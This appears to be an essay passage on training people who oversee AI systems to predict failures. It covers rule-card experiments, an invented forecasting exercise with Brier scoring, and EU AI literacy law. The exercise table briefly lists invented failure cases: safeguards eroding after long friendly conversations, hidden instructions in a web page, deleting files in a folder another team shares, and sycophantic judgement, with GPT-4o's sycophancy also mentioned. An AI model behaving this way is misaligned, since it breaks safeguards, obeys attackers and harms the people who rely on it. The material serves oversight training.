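Shane Mueller, Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and colleagues developed cognitive tutorials for AI, which teach how a system behaves in general, including where it fails. A tutorial might be a walkthrough, a troubleshooting exercise, a set of contrasting cases, a cheat sheet or a ShadowBox exercise. *Explicit Rule Learning* (Linja, 2023), a dissertation that Mueller supervised, tested a version built around rule cards. Each card has an if-then rule about the system, examples of when it holds and when it doesn't, and an estimate of how often it applies. Trainees then practice predicting the system's output and get immediate feedback.

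Linja first used a program that reads handwritten digits and makes some regular mistakes, such as reading certain 4s as 9s. In the last of four experiments, people without training predicted its output correctly 74 percent of the time. Those who saw only the rule cards scored 85 percent, those who only practiced scored 88, and those who did both scored 91. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance. In the first experiment, people who saw examples without rules or feedback scored only 51 to 56 percent, barely better than guessing.

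The training worked best on unambiguous cases. In the second experiment, some digits fitted more than one rule, and trained people beat untrained people by only 8 percentage points (73 to 65 percent). Linja then removed the ambiguous digits and clarified the instructions, and the advantage grew to 19 points (92 to 73 percent). Overseers can't remove ambiguous transcripts from their work, so if their course includes only clear cases, they may do worse on the job than they did in the course.

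Linja's final experiment taught 47 students rules about how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software behaves. The rules came from 273 statements that drivers had posted online in the six weeks after the software's wider test release in October 2021. One rule was that the car could hesitate at stop signs, waiting for vehicles that had arrived after it. Each student learned two of four rules, then watched 12 videos that froze before the car acted and wrote what they thought it would do next. They scored 30 percent higher on the rules they had learned.

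The students' average trust in the car fell from 3.07 to 2.70 over the session. They had just learned about its failures and faced questions on rules nobody had taught them. A course for overseers should measure prediction and trust separately, since one can rise while the other falls.

### An untested forecasting exercise

The following untested exercise illustrates how a course could use these findings. An instructor prepares five pairs of cases, each made up of an ordinary case and one that looks like it but has a different context, and checks beforehand whether the system fails on each case. Trainees write down the probability of failure for all ten cases before they see any results. In this invented set, the system handles all five ordinary cases correctly and fails on four of the changed ones.

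| Task | What changes | Forecast for ordinary version | Forecast for changed version | Result for changed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a program pass its tests | Two of the tests contradict each other | 10% | 60% | Fails |
| Refuse a dangerous request | The request comes after 80 friendly messages | 10% | 20% | Fails |
| Summarize a web page | The page contains hidden instructions | 10% | 70% | Succeeds |
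| Free up storage space | Another team shares the folder | 20% | 50% | Fails |
| Judge a business plan | The user has already quit their job | 20% | 80% | Fails |

Trainees score their forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. A perfect score is 0. The forecast of 20 percent for the long conversation adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 to the total, and this trainee's average over the ten cases is about 0.17.

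Someone who forecast 10 percent for every case would score 0.33 (0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.1²), while someone who always forecast 40 percent would score 0.24. The second person has a better estimate of the overall failure rate, but neither can tell which cases the system will fail. A trainee who improves from 0.33 to 0.24 may therefore have learned only that rate. The trainee in the table did better than 0.24, although with only ten cases this could be luck.

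The trainee then explains each miss. The long conversation and the hidden instructions account for two-thirds of the total error, so they deserve the most attention. Each explanation should imply something the trainee can check. For example, if the system's safeguards weaken in long conversations, it will fail more often after 80 messages than after 20.

Paired cases make it harder for trainees to succeed with one broad belief, such as that the system is good at coding. But the ordinary version never fails in this set, so trainees could learn to score well by distrusting anything unusual. A real course would need pairs in which the ordinary version fails, and more pairs in which the change makes no difference.

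The instructor should also run each case many times and score forecasts against the failure rate. If a case fails 30 percent of the time and the instructor scores a single run, even a trainee who forecasts exactly that rate will have an average squared error of 0.21.

Rare failures are harder to train people to predict. If a system fails in 1 percent of cases, someone who always forecasts a zero chance of failure gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01 but misses every failure. An instructor can include more failures in the exercise, but should tell trainees how common they are in ordinary use. Otherwise, trainees who see four failures in every ten exercise cases may expect the same rate in ordinary use.

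### Lessons that go out of date

A course about a particular system can become wrong when the developer updates the system. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, 2026) reports on an independent test of the software Linja studied, after more than four years of further improvements. Over 1,000 miles, the testers found that the software controlled the car much better but still often chose the wrong lane. Linja's rules about lanes may therefore still be useful, but the rule about timidity would need checking before being taught again.

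Language models change quickly, and a trainee who has practiced on one version may be more confident about the next than an untrained person would be. An instructor can reduce this problem by rerunning the practice cases on each new version and dropping the lessons that no longer hold. Old cases won't reveal new kinds of failure, so it would probably also help to teach habits that don't depend on the version, such as asking what would happen if the same request came later in a conversation or the agent had different tools.

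Better predictions also don't necessarily lead to better decisions. For example, an auditor who correctly predicts a failure may have no power to delay a release. Still, in a driving-simulator study with 65 participants, Feinauer found that instruction with game-like elements improved both people's mental models of an automated car and how they relied on it. Unlike many overseers, though, drivers can act immediately on what they learn by taking the wheel.

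### The AI Act's literacy duty

European law requires many organizations to take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, but it no longer sets a standard for how good that understanding must be. The original Article 4 of the AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The European Parliament wanted to keep a requirement.

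The final version, a compromise, became law as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lawmakers adopted the package on July 8, 2026, and it took effect on July 27. Under the current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy," but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

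The change makes the duty easier to meet, especially for small companies, which might struggle to prove that every employee knows enough. It also lets a company comply without finding out whether its training works. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. An employee could learn much about those risks and still be unable to predict when the company's own system will fail. The separate requirements in Article 14 for overseeing high-risk systems come closer to requiring that ability.

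The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. These could include a short prediction test, which would give employers a cheap way to check their training without creating a new legal standard.

### Changing the work instead

An organization can also change how overseers work so that less depends on any one person's mental model. The simplest change is to show advice on whether to trust the AI alongside each of its answers, but in the 2023 experiments this was not a reliable substitute for training. With the advice, people who had taken no lessons did somewhat better on traffic lights and worse on exam questions, though neither difference was statistically significant after correction. They also took about six seconds longer per exam question. Adding the advice to the lessons did not improve on the lessons alone for either task.

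Before testing, overseers could write down what they expect and which results would change their minds. If OpenAI's reviewers had done this for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, someone might have noticed that none of the results they were looking for would count as evidence of sycophancy. Written predictions also make it harder to claim afterward that a surprising result was expected, though they can't help with failures that nobody thought to make predictions about.

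Outside reviewers are more likely to think of one, because they may not share the staff's assumptions. They can also catch ordinary mistakes, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey. But outsiders are expensive, often have limited access, and may have learned the same mistaken ideas as everyone else in their field. The case for both measures rests on examples like these, since none of these experiments compared either measure with training.

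In principle, training and written predictions work well together. Trainees need practice with feedback, and professional overseers already run many tests whose results they don't know in advance. An auditor who takes a minute to write down a forecast before each test gets a new practice case on a current model.
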